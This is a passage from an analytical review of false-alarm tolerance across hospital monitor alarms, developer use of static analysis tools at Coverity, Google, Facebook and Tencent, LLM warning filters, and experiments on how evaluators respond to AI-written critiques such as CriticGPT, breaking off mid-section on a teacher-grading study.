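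Recent reviews have found little other evidence on safety. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* covered nine studies published between 2021 and 2025. Few of them measured patient outcomes, and none was a large randomised trial across several hospitals. The review cites a meta-analysis that found only a small overall effect on the number of alarms. Ong and colleagues describe the safety effects as uncertain.

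### Why attention might not recover

Afua Kunadu, who presented the Harlem results, thought staff were still conditioned to expect useless alarms and that it "may take years to recondition clinicians". This is plausible, but slow relearning would keep responses at their old level rather than make them fall from 60% to 12% in three months. The first measurement may have been taken during a burst of effort after the training sessions, which then wore off.

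Precision, the share of alarms that are useful, may also have improved too little to change anyone's behaviour. If every alarm that Harlem removed was useless, precision would have risen by a factor of 4.5/1.3, or about 3.5. Staff might well notice an increase from 13% to 45%. But if only 1% of alarms had been useful, the new figure would be 3.5%, and staff would still be right to expect that almost any alarm needed no action. By the same reasoning, the cut that Sowan and colleagues describe could have raised precision by a factor of at most 1.5, and nurses' attitudes to alarms hardly changed in that study.

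Few studies report precision before and after a change. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the share of alarms that were false fell from 79.5% to 48.9% after nurses received training. But the number of true alarms rose from about 141 to 262. Better alarm management would not normally increase the number of true alarms, so the patients or the way observers classified alarms may have differed between the two periods.

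Cutting alarms may also do little to reduce a nurse's workload. If she was already ignoring an alarm, removing it makes the unit quieter but gives her no more time to reach other patients. A unit with too few nurses could remove most of its useless alarms and still respond late to the alarms that remain.

Finally, excess alarms may have reduced nurses' attention less than the theory assumes. Nurses in Philadelphia already answered actionable alarms far faster than other alarms. If nurses elsewhere sort alarms this well, removing the ones they rightly ignore won't make them much faster at answering the others. Average response times could even get worse if many of the removed alarms were quick to answer, such as infusion pump alarms that sounded while a nurse was at the bedside.

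### What a decisive trial would measure

A better trial would randomise many units and compare responses to the same kinds of patient emergency under the old and new settings. The monitors would have to silently record the alarms that the new settings suppressed, so that researchers could check whether any mattered. They would also need to time responses from when the patient's condition changed. If they started timing when the alarm sounded, a unit with a 15-second alarm delay could appear to respond as quickly as before while its patients waited 15 seconds longer.

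*Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*, a protocol from a London hospital, describes a trial in which all 200 patients wear the same sensors but staff receive alerts for only half of them. This separates the effect of the alerts from the effect of wearing a monitor, although 200 patients are too few to detect a difference in rare harms.

To test whether attention recovers, the trial should last at least a year and record both staffing and precision. Some of the units with new settings should also receive regular figures on how many of the remaining alarms needed action. If they improved faster than the other units with new settings, slow relearning would be a likely cause of the delay. If neither group improved even though precision rose a lot and staffing was adequate, false alarms would be a much less convincing explanation for why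 staff neglect alarms.

Such a trial would be expensive because actionable alarms are rare on ordinary wards. The larger Philadelphia filming study recorded one about every 11 hours, so observing 500 in each group would take about 5,500 hours of video per group. Intensive care units would need far less filming, since a larger share of their alarms are actionable. To assess patient safety, the researchers could measure how long patients have dangerously low oxygen before anyone helps them. Such episodes are much more common than deaths, and their length is closely tied to how fast staff respond.

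## What developers say they will tolerate: interviews and surveys

Many developers can stop running a static analysis tool if it annoys them, whereas a nurse can't unplug a monitor for that reason. Researchers have therefore asked developers what puts them off these tools and, in one survey at Microsoft, how many false warnings they would accept.

### What the first interviews found

For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (Johnson, Song and colleagues, 2013), researchers interviewed 20 developers, of whom 16 worked at a large company and 4 were graduate students with industry experience. Most also demonstrated how they used a tool, talking through their decisions as they went. All 20 thought static analysis was worth using, but most had complaints about it:

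| Subject of complaint | Developers (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Understanding the warnings | 19 |
| Customising the tool | 17 |
| Fitting the tool into their work | 15 |
| The tool's output | 14 |
| Using the tool as a team | 9 |

The figure of 14 covers complaints about false positives, the volume of warnings and the way tools present them, and Johnson and colleagues give no separate count for false positives. Some developers said that false positives and long lists would bother them less if the tool organised its output better. One recalled a long list of warnings without context as "a bunch of junk to sift through".

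The most common complaint was that tools don't adequately explain what is wrong, why it matters or what to do instead. A developer who doesn't understand a warning can't tell whether it is a false positive. Others disliked having to leave their editor to read the results, or waiting for a slow tool to finish.

Johnson and colleagues interviewed only people who had used these tools, and they acknowledge that outlining their research goals at the start may have prompted some of the answers. Twenty interviews can show what kinds of complaints developers have, but not how common each one is.

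A later case study, *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (Wadhams, 2024), suggests that the presentation of warnings matters. It describes a script that copied a tool's warnings into the issue tracker one organisation's developers already used. The script reformatted the warnings without making them more accurate, but the developers said it made them more willing to use the tool, though they may not have gone on to use it more.

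### How many false warnings would Microsoft developers accept?

For *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to take a survey, and 375 replied. In one question, they asked developers for the highest "false positive rate" they would tolerate, meaning the share of a tool's results that are false (the false discovery rate).

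The paper plots the answers as a reverse cumulative curve. The height of the curve at any rate is the percentage of developers who would accept at least that rate. It stands at 90% for a rate of 5%, 47% for 15% and 24% for 20%. These groups overlap, because anyone who would accept 20% would also accept 15% and 5%. Subtracting each figure from the one before gives the share of developers whose limit fell in each range:

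| Highest acceptable share of false warnings | Developers |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | 10% |
| 5% to just under 15% | 43% |
| 15% to just under 20% | 23% |
| 20% or more | 24% |

The median developer's limit was therefore at least 5% but below 15%. In a list of 20 warnings, a rate of 5% means one false warning, 15% means three and 20% means four. Going from one false warning to four would reduce the share of developers who found the tool acceptable from 90% to 24%.

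Christakis and Bird advise toolmakers to aim for a false-positive rate no higher than 15–20%, and note that the makers of Coverity, a commercial tool, also aimed for less than 20%. But 76% of their respondents set a limit below 20%, and 53% set one below 15%. These answers suggest that a toolmaker would need a lower limit for most developers to find the rate acceptable.

### Are false positives the main reason developers stop?

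In the same survey, developers chose and ranked up to five pain points from a list of 15. A first place added one point to an item's score, a second place half a point, a third place a third of a point, and so on. Unwanted checks that were on by default scored highest, followed by bad warning messages and then false positives. Typical unwanted checks enforced a naming convention the team didn't use or looked for spelling mistakes in comments.

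The ranking depends on a narrow meaning of "false positive". If the term covered every warning that developers don't act on, as Google's "effective false positive" does, all three leading complaints would be largely about false positives.

Only 9% of respondents, or about 34 people, had used program analysis and then stopped. Of these, 24% said their team no longer required it and 18% had moved to a team or company that didn't use it. Another 21% couldn't find a suitable tool, about half of them because of the programming language they worked in. False positives were not among the three main reasons, although they could account for some of the remaining 37%.

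Christakis and Bird nevertheless conclude that high false positive rates lead to disuse. The reasons people gave for stopping only weakly support this, but counting only those who stopped would miss developers who ignore the results of a tool their team still runs. One respondent said of their own team's tool that "so many people ignore it because it can have a lot of false positives". Ignoring a tool's results is closer to alarm fatigue than abandoning the tool is.

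Reviews of the research usually rank false positives as the top problem. In *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*, Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold (2024) reviewed 89 papers about tools that search code for security flaws. More than two-thirds mentioned false positives as a problem, nearly twice as many as mentioned poor output, the next most common complaint. These counts don't measure how serious each problem is, because a passing remark counted as much as a detailed finding. Some papers may also have repeated results from the same earlier surveys.

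A survey that asked people why they ignored warnings provides better evidence. In *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?*, Abdelaziz, Alsaghir and Ali (2026) surveyed 150 people who develop or audit smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. About 35% said they never ignored a warning. Another 33% said they ignored warnings mainly because of false positives, 19% because of unclear explanations and 12% because of lack of time. False positives were therefore the main reason for about half of those who ignored warnings.

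High false positive rates and outdated tools each reduced confidence in the tools for 71% of respondents, and a lack of explanations did so for 65%. Nearly all said they were more confident in a warning that came with an explanation. A toolmaker could therefore lose users' trust even after removing most of the false warnings.

High accuracy doesn't ensure that developers will act on a tool's warnings. Motwani and Brun (2023), in *Understanding Why and Predicting When Developers Adhere to Code-Quality Standards*, describe giving a Microsoft product team a tool that was 95% accurate at finding violations of an important coding standard. The team considered only about 45% of the tool's correct warnings worth fixing. Some of the others concerned test code or code that wasn't about to ship, and some fixes would have slowed the program down.

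If "95% accurate" means that 95 of every 100 warnings were correct, the team wanted to fix about 43 of those 95. The tool would then have met the 5% false-positive limit that 90% of Christakis and Bird's respondents accepted, yet more than half of its warnings would have been effective false positives. This was one team and one standard, but *Deploying Static Analysis* (2022) describes a similar pattern. It puts false positives at very roughly 20% of warnings and says that correct warnings of little interest usually outnumber them.

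### When a missed bug is very costly

Christakis and Bird also asked developers to choose between fewer false positives and finding more real bugs. Developers split almost evenly, with 49.3% choosing fewer false positives and 50.7% choosing to find more bugs. If all 375 answered, the difference was about five people.

The near-tie is surprising because "misses too many issues" came second to last among the pain points. Developers notice the false warnings they read, but often don't find out about bugs the tool missed. They may therefore complain mostly about false alarms, but still accept more of them to catch more bugs when reminded of the missed ones.

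Another question was when developers were most willing to put up with false positives. Given two options, 55% chose cases where false positives are easy to recognise, and the rest chose cases where the tool is analysing critical code. Both answers make sense, since an easy check wastes less time and a bug in critical code does more harm.

Developers concerned with security often accept far more false alarms. Ami, Moran and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 practitioners for *False negative*, and nearly all would accept many false positives to avoid missing a vulnerability. Most would tolerate a false positive rate far above 20%, and some would tolerate 80% or more. One who worked on car sensors didn't care about ten false positives but said of a missed flaw, "that one is going to kill you", because a bug in the sensors could kill people or cost millions.

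However, several of the interviews show that even tolerant developers expect some useful warnings in return. One said they would read 100 false positives if they expected to find genuine problems among them, but had rejected tools that found none. Two others had used tools where about 80% of the warnings were false. One told their employer that the tool was a waste of time. The other's company was still using its tool, although even the correct warnings rarely identified serious problems. That developer also recalled that the company had adopted a tool to meet a regulatory requirement, so continued use may not indicate tolerance.

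Whether a false discovery rate is acceptable thus depends on how much the correct warnings are worth in a particular job. One of the practitioners also recognised a risk of high tolerance, which is that a developer who has dismissed many warnings may dismiss a real one because it looks familiar.

*Do Developers Use Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools Straight Out of the Box?* (Bennett, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found a similar preference in a survey of 175 people who used security tools. Those who had changed their tools' settings switched rules on more often than off. In this group, 88% ranked finding more vulnerabilities as their first or second reason, while only about a fifth ranked reducing the number of warnings that high. But these people still used the tools and had bothered to adjust them, so the survey missed anyone who had given up because of false alarms.

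*Why do or why don't software developers use static analysis tools?* (Umann and Porkoláb, 2025) reviews six studies of developers, including the one by Bennett and colleagues. Umann and Porkoláb see a sharp contrast between security users and developers in general, who they say prefer fewer false positives. The near-tie at Microsoft suggests a weaker contrast. Opinion may also have shifted over time. *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?* (O'Callahan, 2017) is a blog post by a former researcher in the field. O'Callahan recalls that specialists once assumed nobody would use a tool with many false positives, but reports seeing projects work through "reams" of them. This is one person's impression, and the post gives no rates.

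### Why a stated limit may not predict behaviour

Developers asked what false-positive rate they would tolerate have to imagine a tool, the bugs it finds and the time each warning takes. If one person imagines dismissing a style warning in five seconds and another imagines taking 15 minutes to check a possible security hole, their limits aren't comparable. Even one person's limit may vary with the situation. In *How Developers Engage with Static Analysis Tools in Different Contexts* (Vassallo, Panichella and colleagues, 2020), 71% of the developers surveyed said they paid attention to different kinds of warning depending on whether they were writing code, reviewing a colleague's code or running automatic checks on submitted changes.

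The rate can also mean different things. Ami and colleagues asked for an acceptable ratio of false positives to true positives, while Christakis and Bird asked for false positives as a share of all results. Eighty false warnings for every 100 true ones would be a false discovery rate of 44%, not 80%. Some practitioners clearly meant a share of all warnings, but we can't assume they all did.

*Deploying Static Analysis* cautions that some developers mistake many true warnings for false ones. If 10% of a tool's warnings are false and a developer also rejects a tenth of the true ones, the developer will believe that 19% are false. That developer might abandon the tool for exceeding a 15% limit that it actually meets.

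The smart-contract study shows how hard it is to tell how many false warnings developers will tolerate from the tools they choose. Most respondents (77%) had used Slither. In a test for reentrancy, a flaw that can let an attacker withdraw money repeatedly, Slither flagged about 18% of sound contracts. About half the contracts in the test were faulty, so only about 15% of the warnings were false. If one contract in ten had the flaw, about 62% of the warnings would be false. We can't tell how many false warnings Slither's users put up with unless we know how common the flaw was in their own work.

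Christakis and Bird also found that what developers said they wanted from tools was a poor guide to what went wrong in practice. They classified 256 urgent failures in Microsoft's online services, and 65% were reliability errors. Yet developers in the survey ranked reliability only ninth among 13 kinds of problem they wanted tools to detect. This might be because they doubted that tools could find such errors, as only 30% thought a tool could have caught the ones they had met.

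An employer can require a tool that its developers would reject. At Tencent, developers have to review every warning, and a second person checks the ones they call false. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* reports that more than 90% of the warnings are false, counting cases that the study left out of its dataset. That is far above the limit most Microsoft developers set, but it reflects the company's decision to catch as many bugs as possible, so it doesn't show that Tencent's developers are more tolerant.

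## What happened when companies deployed bug-finding tools

Companies that sell or run bug-finding tools have seen what developers do with real warnings, often over many years, whereas survey answers describe tools that developers imagine. The companies' accounts include large numbers but no control groups, and most come from the people who built the tools, who had a product to sell or a project to defend.

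### Coverity's limits

Coverity began selling a university research tool in 2002, and by the end of 2009 about 700 customers had licensed it. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) write that a false positive rate above 30% easily leads people to ignore the tool, and that real bugs get lost among the false ones. The company aimed for less than 20% in its "stable" checkers, each of which looks for one kind of bug. When it had to choose, it usually preferred giving fewer false positives to finding more bugs.

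Nine of the ten authors had worked for Coverity, and the tenth advised it. Their two figures are shares of warnings and summarise experience with customers. Bessey and colleagues publish no data on how use of the tool changed as the false-positive rate rose. They also saw many customers during sales trials, in which an engineer typically ran the tool on a company's code in the morning and presented the results that afternoon. A false-positive rate that spoils a sales meeting may still be low enough for the tool to be worth its users' time.

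The first few warnings mattered far more than later ones. If about the first three were false, people tended to say the tool "sucks". If false positives occurred at random, the first three warnings would all be false in about 1 in 125 trials at a 20% false positive rate, 1 in 37 at 30% and 1 in 8 at 50%. In practice, false positives probably cluster, because a tool that misinterprets a coding habit will repeat the mistake wherever that habit occurs. A single absurd warning could also do a lot of damage by helping the internal opponents of whoever had championed the tool.

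Developers also rejected true warnings. One was told that the body of a loop could never run, and replied that a loop always executes at least once. Another insisted that the C standard lets a program write one place past the end of an array. Bessey and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which people label a warning false because they don't understand it, trust the tool less, and then dismiss the next difficult warning more readily. Because of this cycle, the researchers stopped expecting better technology to eliminate false positives.

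Coverity responded by not reporting some bugs that it could find. For many years it left out checkers for concurrency errors, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. These errors were not too difficult to find, but they were hard to explain to many users. The company used its most sophisticated analysis to suppress false warnings, which didn't require users to follow the reasoning. It therefore kept its false positive rate low partly by missing bugs, and Bessey and colleagues don't estimate how many.

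Some customers ignored warnings for reasons unrelated to false positives. In numerous trials, developers who saw a clear and serious error shrugged. Companies with more than about 1,000 warnings often recorded the existing ones and fixed only new ones. This is a reasonable policy for old code that works, because any change might break it. But someone counting unfixed warnings could easily mistake it for alarm fatigue.

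### Why false warnings accumulate

Chou, who worked at Coverity and later co-wrote the 2010 account, points out in the one-page paper *False Positives Over Time* (2005) that developers fix real defects but tend to leave false positives in the code. Suppose a tool's first run gives 100 warnings, 20 of them false, and the team fixes all 80 real bugs. A month later, new code adds 10 warnings, 2 of them false. The list now has 30 warnings, of which 22 (73%) are false, although the tool is as accurate as before.

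A tool can avoid this by remembering which warnings users have dismissed. It has to recognise those warnings even after the surrounding code has changed. Chou reports that users very much disliked seeing dismissed warnings return. Users could also mark false positives in the code itself, but they were unwilling to do this until the tool had proved good at finding bugs.

In *Which Warnings Should I Fix First?*, Kim and Ernst (2007) examined warnings from three tools on three programs. Bug fixes removed only 6% to 9% of the warnings over one to four years of development. The rest could build up into a backlog, although they weren't necessarily false.

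The Linux kernel provides a better test of whether false positives put developers off, because its developers recorded a verdict on each warning they examined. Guo and Engler's *Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports* analysed 2,125 warnings from Coverity's tool between February 2006 and December 2007. Engler was also the adviser in the group that wrote Coverity's account. The table lists the nine checkers with enough warnings to compare, ordered by false positive rate, though the paper doesn't give the rates themselves.

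| Checker | False positive rank (12 = highest) | Examined, first scan | Examined, later scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe use before null test | 2 | 65% | 48% |
| Resource leak | 4 | 52% | 56% |
| Read of uninitialised values | 5 | 84% | 88% |
| Dead code | 6 | 71% | 88% |
| Null pointer dereference | 7 | 54% | 46% |
| Static buffer overrun | 8 | 74% | 82% |
| Unsafe use of negative return value | 10 | 36% | 43% |
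| Use of a resource after freeing it | 11 | 72% | 41% |
| Unsafe use of null return value | 12 | 72% | 37% |

The share of warnings that developers examined fell only from 63% to 59% across all checkers in later scans, but it fell by far the most for the two checkers with the highest false positive rates. Guo and Engler conclude that developers lost interest in those two after seeing too many false positives. The results for the other checkers support this less clearly. The share rose slightly for the checker with the third-highest false positive rate and fell 17 points for the one with the second-lowest.

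When developers had marked a warning in a file as false in one scan, they examined 56% of the file's warnings in the next, compared with 67% when they had marked one as a true bug. This gap could reflect distrust of the tool, or extra interest in a file that had just turned out to contain a bug. When they had examined none of the file's previous warnings, they examined 50% of the new ones, probably in part because nobody was maintaining some of those files.

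### Google's three attempts with FindBugs

Google spent several years trying to get its engineers to use FindBugs, a tool that searches Java programs for common patterns of error. Sadowski and colleagues describe three failed attempts.

In 2006, Google began running FindBugs every night on its entire codebase and listing the results on a central dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers looked at the dashboard. Visiting it was not part of their normal work, and they found it distracting to separate new warnings from old ones.

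A small team then sorted through the new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important ones. In May 2009, during a company-wide week devoted to FindBugs warnings, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings. Of those they reviewed, 1,746 (44%) led to a bug report, but engineers fixed only 640 (16%).

Many of the warnings identified real bugs that weren't important enough to fix. Of the reviewed warnings, 84% were effective false positives if only a fix counts as positive action, or about 56% if filing a report also counts. These engineers had set aside time for the task, so unread warnings don't explain the low number of fixes.

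In the third attempt, FindBugs ran whenever an engineer sent a change for code review, where a colleague reads new code before it enters the codebase. The tool posted its warnings as comments. Engineers could hide false positives and filter the comments by confidence, so two people reading the same change might see different warnings. Engineers lost trust in the tool because of effective false positives, and the individual settings caused confusion. Google stopped running FindBugs this way in 2011, when it replaced its review software.

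Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues add in *Tricorder* (2015) that the comments were sometimes late or out of date. By 2014, only 35 developers at Google ran FindBugs from the command line, and 20 of them did so just once.

False positives clearly contributed to the third failure. The dashboard would probably have failed even with a perfect tool, because engineers who never opened it couldn't find out how good its warnings were.

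### The rules Google adopted

Google now sets different limits for different stages of an engineer's work. The strictest apply to checks built into the compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run. When one of these checks finds a problem, it stops the build until the engineer changes the code. Such a check must produce no effective false positives, report problems that are easy to understand and fix, and cover only correctness, not style. Google fixes every existing instance of the problem before switching the check on, which avoids the kind of backlog Chou described.

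A compiler can also print a warning and let the build continue. Google tries never to use this option. In a later account, Google says it repeatedly found that developers ignored compiler warnings.

Checks that aren't reliable enough to stop a build can appear in code review through a system called Tricorder, which allows up to 10% effective false positives. A bad comment at this stage wastes some reading time but doesn't block anyone, and people in a code review already expect imperfect feedback. By default, Tricorder shows most warnings only on lines the engineer has changed.

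Each comment has a button marked "Not useful". A reviewer can also click "Please fix", and if the tool has suggested a correction, the author can click "Apply fix". Google uses these clicks to score each check:

not-useful rate = not useful / (not useful + please fix + apply fix)

A check that reaches 10% goes on probation, and its creator has to show progress in improving it. Above 25%, Google may turn it off immediately, although the Tricorder team usually helps fix it instead. The overall rate was about 5% in late 2014, and the most successful checks had rates between 0% and 3%.

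These figures are low partly because Google repairs or removes the checks that annoy people. They also leave out warnings that developers read and ignore, which are effective false positives, because the formula counts only warnings that someone clicks on. Suppose developers see 100 warnings, click "Please fix" on 45 and "Not useful" on 5, and ignore the rest. The not-useful rate is 10%, but 55% of the warnings were effective false positives. The rate can also overstate effective false positives, because many developers fix a problem without clicking anything.

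Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings a day and received an average of 716 "Please fix" clicks and 48 "Not useful" clicks, so fewer than 1% of findings received either. Most findings were about unchanged lines, so they didn't appear in the review. Google could not measure how many of the rest anyone read, so it could not calculate the share that developers ignored.

The button still helped the team find out why people disliked a warning. One check looked for calls that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a developer complained that the check was wrong. It was right every time, but the developers hadn't realised that the function accepted only one kind of placeholder. The team added that fact to the message and the complaints stopped.

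Many developers at Google had used their individual settings to hide warnings from a tool that checked HTML, the language of web pages. When Google removed that option, it learned from the complaints that the tool was almost always unhelpful, and switched it off. If each user can silence a bad alarm privately, the people responsible for it may never learn that it is bad.

### Where the 10% limit came from

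In a footnote, Sadowski and colleagues say that the first author originally chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily". They defend it as an apparent "sweet spot" for developer satisfaction and say that it matches the limit for similar systems at other companies. Their 2015 paper names Coverity as one system with a 10% limit, but Coverity's own account gives a target of 20%. Coverity may have used different limits at different times. Either way, a match between companies is weak support for the limit if each company chose its own by judgement or copied it from another.

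Coverity's target covers only wrong warnings, while Google's 10% limit covers all effective false positives, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. Neither Google paper compares that limit with one of 5% or 20%. Google also changed other things when it moved from FindBugs to Tricorder, including where warnings appeared, who could hide them and how easily developers could complain. Tricorder's success shows that 10% can work as part of such a system, but Google might have done just as well with 15%. The median limit in the Microsoft survey, between 5% and 15%, is compatible with Google's choice but doesn't show which limit is best.

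### The same analysis in two places at Facebook

Facebook's experience is better evidence that the false positive rate isn't the only thing that matters. Its static analysis tool, Infer, originally ran once a night on the whole Android codebase and produced a list of bugs. The Infer team looked through the list and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false.

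The team then had Infer comment on new changes during code review. The analysis and its estimated false positive rate stayed the same, but developers fixed more than 70% of the issues Infer reported. They explained that they no longer had to stop other work and remember how unfamiliar code worked. A warning about a change they had just made was also much more likely to be relevant to them.

The difference is too large to be chance, even with only 20 to 30 issues in the first group. But Facebook didn't randomly assign warnings to the two places. The nightly list included old bugs in code that people were already using, while the review comments concerned new code. Bugs that survive testing and use tend to be less serious. When Google surveyed its developers about one set of checks, they called 74% of the issues flagged by the compiler real problems, but only 21% of those found in code already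 in the codebase. Some of the improvement at Facebook therefore probably came from showing developers more important bugs, as well as from better timing.

Facebook later added a check for data races, errors in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once and at least one changes it. Developers fixed about half of the reported races. By a literal reading of Google's definition, the other half were effective false positives, a rate five times the 10% limit. But the developers said they appreciated the reports, because these errors are hard to track down by other means. Coverity had given up on this type of bug for years, so a strict limit can exclude checks that developers would want.

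Facebook decides who sees a warning about a security flaw by how reliable the warning is. Warnings from the most reliable checks appear as comments on the developer's code change. Less certain ones go to a security engineer on duty, who decides whether to raise them with the developer, and the least certain go into a list that specialists can search. The company can then keep looking for serious flaws without showing every doubtful warning to everyone.

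### When acting on a warning causes harm

The bad warnings described so far wasted time or reduced trust, but a developer can also do damage by acting on one. In 2006, a maintainer of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, was dealing with warnings from Valgrind about OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Valgrind checks a program's memory use while the program runs, so it isn't a static analysis tool. It reported that OpenSSL was using memory before giving it a value, which is often a bug.

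The use was deliberate and harmless, because OpenSSL mixed the memory's contents into its random number generator as a possible extra source of unpredictability. The maintainer asked about the relevant lines on an OpenSSL mailing list, where a member of the project favoured removing them if that helped with debugging. The maintainer then removed two nearly identical lines from Debian's version. One of them also mixed in the genuinely random data the generator depended on.

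Without it, only the program's process ID varied between runs, and on a standard system that ID had at most 32,768 possible values. An attacker could therefore generate every possible key of a given type and size in advance. The flaw went unnoticed until 2008 and also affected Ubuntu and other systems based on Debian.

Valgrind's report was accurate, but the right response was to leave the code alone or change it with great care. Because the developer acted on the report, it would not have been an effective false positive under Google's definition, and the change would have counted as a success in Facebook's fix rate. Measures based on whether developers act on reports don't distinguish good fixes from harmful ones, so a company that relies on them also needs to check what the fixes do.

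The risk extends beyond encryption, though one famous case can't show how often this happens. Google gives the example of a developer who responds to a warning about unused code by making the program use it, so that untested and possibly faulty code runs. Guo and Engler quote a kernel developer who suspected a colleague of trying to fix as many of Coverity's warnings as possible without investigating each one. Someone under pressure to clear a list of warnings has a reason to choose whichever change makes each one disappear.

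### Language models that filter warnings

O'Callahan recalls that reducing false positives took much of the effort in every static analysis project. Language models can now do some of this work by reading a warning and the surrounding code to judge whether the bug is real. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, the 2026 study of 433 warnings at Tencent, tested several such filters. The best ones combined a language model with further static analysis, and removed 94% to 98% of the false positives while keeping most of the true warnings. They took less than two minutes per warning, compared with 10 to 20 for a person, and cost at most 12 US cents per warning.

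The sample contained 328 false warnings and 105 true ones, so these filters would leave about 7 to 20 false warnings. If they kept every true warning, precision would rise from 24% to between 84% and 94%, far more than most changes to an analysis tool could achieve. The upper end of that range would meet a 10% limit on false warnings.

Precision in everyday use could be lower, because false warnings are more common at Tencent than in this sample. If 900 of 1,000 warnings were false, the same filters would leave between 18 and 54 false ones. Even if the filters kept all 100 true warnings, between 15% and 35% of the remaining warnings would be false. The false warnings that the study left out may be easier to filter, which would lower that share.

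A filter can also discard warnings about real bugs, and precision is a poor measure of how many. If a filter at Tencent discarded a tenth of the 105 true warnings, precision would still be between about 82% and 93%, only a point or two lower than if it had kept them all. Developers would see a list with far fewer false positives and have no way of knowing that about 10 real bugs were missing from it.

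A company could estimate how many real bugs it had discarded by having people check a random sample of the discarded warnings. In this example, about 3% of them would be real bugs, so a sample of 100 would contain about three. Checking the sample would take a person 17 to 33 hours, which is a lot of work for a rough estimate but much less than reviewing every warning by hand.

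## What happens when people are shown AI-written critiques

A developer who doubts a static analysis warning can usually check it by reading the code, but an evaluator who doubts an AI-written critique may not be able to check it, because people often turn to a critic when an answer is hard to judge. False critiques may teach evaluators to ignore critiques, including correct ones, as alarm fatigue predicts. Evaluators may also believe a false critique and mark down a good answer. If those ratings are used in training, the model learns to avoid things it was doing right.

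Experiments so far have found more evidence of belief than of fatigue, but few of them lasted long enough to detect fatigue.

### Critiques of summaries

In an early test at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model to criticise summaries of stories and articles (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). They then asked paid labellers to list as many faults in a summary as they could. Some labellers worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques written by the model, each with the model's estimate of how helpful it was, and could adopt any of them with a click.

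Labellers shown AI-written critiques listed about 50% more faults. That could have meant they were more thorough or just more gullible, so the researchers also used summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a flaw. Assisted labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those working alone. The writers judged 71% of the assisted labellers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of those from unassisted labellers.

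The critic therefore helped people find real flaws without making their criticisms noticeably less reliable. But because labellers made more criticisms overall, they also made more invalid ones. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, or roughly 70%. The average rating of model-written summaries also fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 when labellers had help. Much of that drop was probably deserved, since they were finding more real flaws, but some may have come from believing false criticisms.

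Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that most research on helping people supervise capable models tests whether a judge reaches the right verdict, and far less of it tests whether the judge has found the real problem. Most of these studies would count a judge as correct for rejecting a faulty answer because of an imaginary fault.

### CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues applied the same idea to code, testing CriticGPT on two kinds of bug. They had contractors insert the first kind into ChatGPT's answers and asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least one time in three. The second kind occurred naturally, in answers where an earlier contractor had spotted a problem. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find and usually more serious, but less typical of ChatGPT's own mistakes.

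The code was in Python, and the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the language. They took a median of about 50 minutes to write each critique and could run the code and consult manuals. Some started with CriticGPT's comments already on the form. They could keep, edit or delete each comment and add their own.

Contractors who had CriticGPT's help wrote more comprehensive critiques than those who worked alone. Their critiques contained hallucinated flaws and nitpicks more often than those written without help, but less often than CriticGPT's own. McAleese and colleagues say that contractors commonly deleted suggested comments, but don't give a rate. Contractors also commonly left comments unchanged, and added or rewrote them less often.

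The intermediate rate suggests that people rejected some false criticisms and accepted others. Accepting all of them would have made their critiques about as unreliable as CriticGPT's, while catching all of them should have left people doing no worse than contractors working alone. The form may have encouraged acceptance, because a comment stayed in unless someone decided to delete it.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

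The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged. If it flagged half of the answers, the contractors would have marked down 12% of the total, but if it flagged a quarter, they would have marked down 6%, the same as without a critic. Some of the problems may also have been imaginary, since only the contractors who accepted them checked them. But contractors did not substantially lower the rating for the other 76% of flagged answers, so they weren't treating every complaint as a serious flaw.

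Critics that reported more problems caught more bugs but also made more false claims. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance with a sampling method that favoured longer or shorter critiques, but they did not know which balance would most improve the evaluators' work. Finding out would have meant collecting ratings and training a model at each setting, which they considered too expensive. No one seems to have published such an experiment since, although OpenAI later favoured precision in a code reviewer for software engineers.

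They also warned that a critic could introduce new, consistent biases into the ratings. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) includes a tiny example of how this might happen. Four people who had read the same AI-written critique rated a research paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean the ratings were more accurate. Averaging removes errors only if the raters make different ones, so if they all believe the same false critique, the average will be wrong too.

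### Accepting criticism that is too harsh

The clearest recent evidence that people defer to unfair AI criticism comes from school grading. For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The suggested grade was always wrong, because each teacher saw work that deserved either an 8 or a 2. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to a colleague or an AI system, then asked the teachers for their own grade.

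They measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who simply kept the 5 would be three points away.

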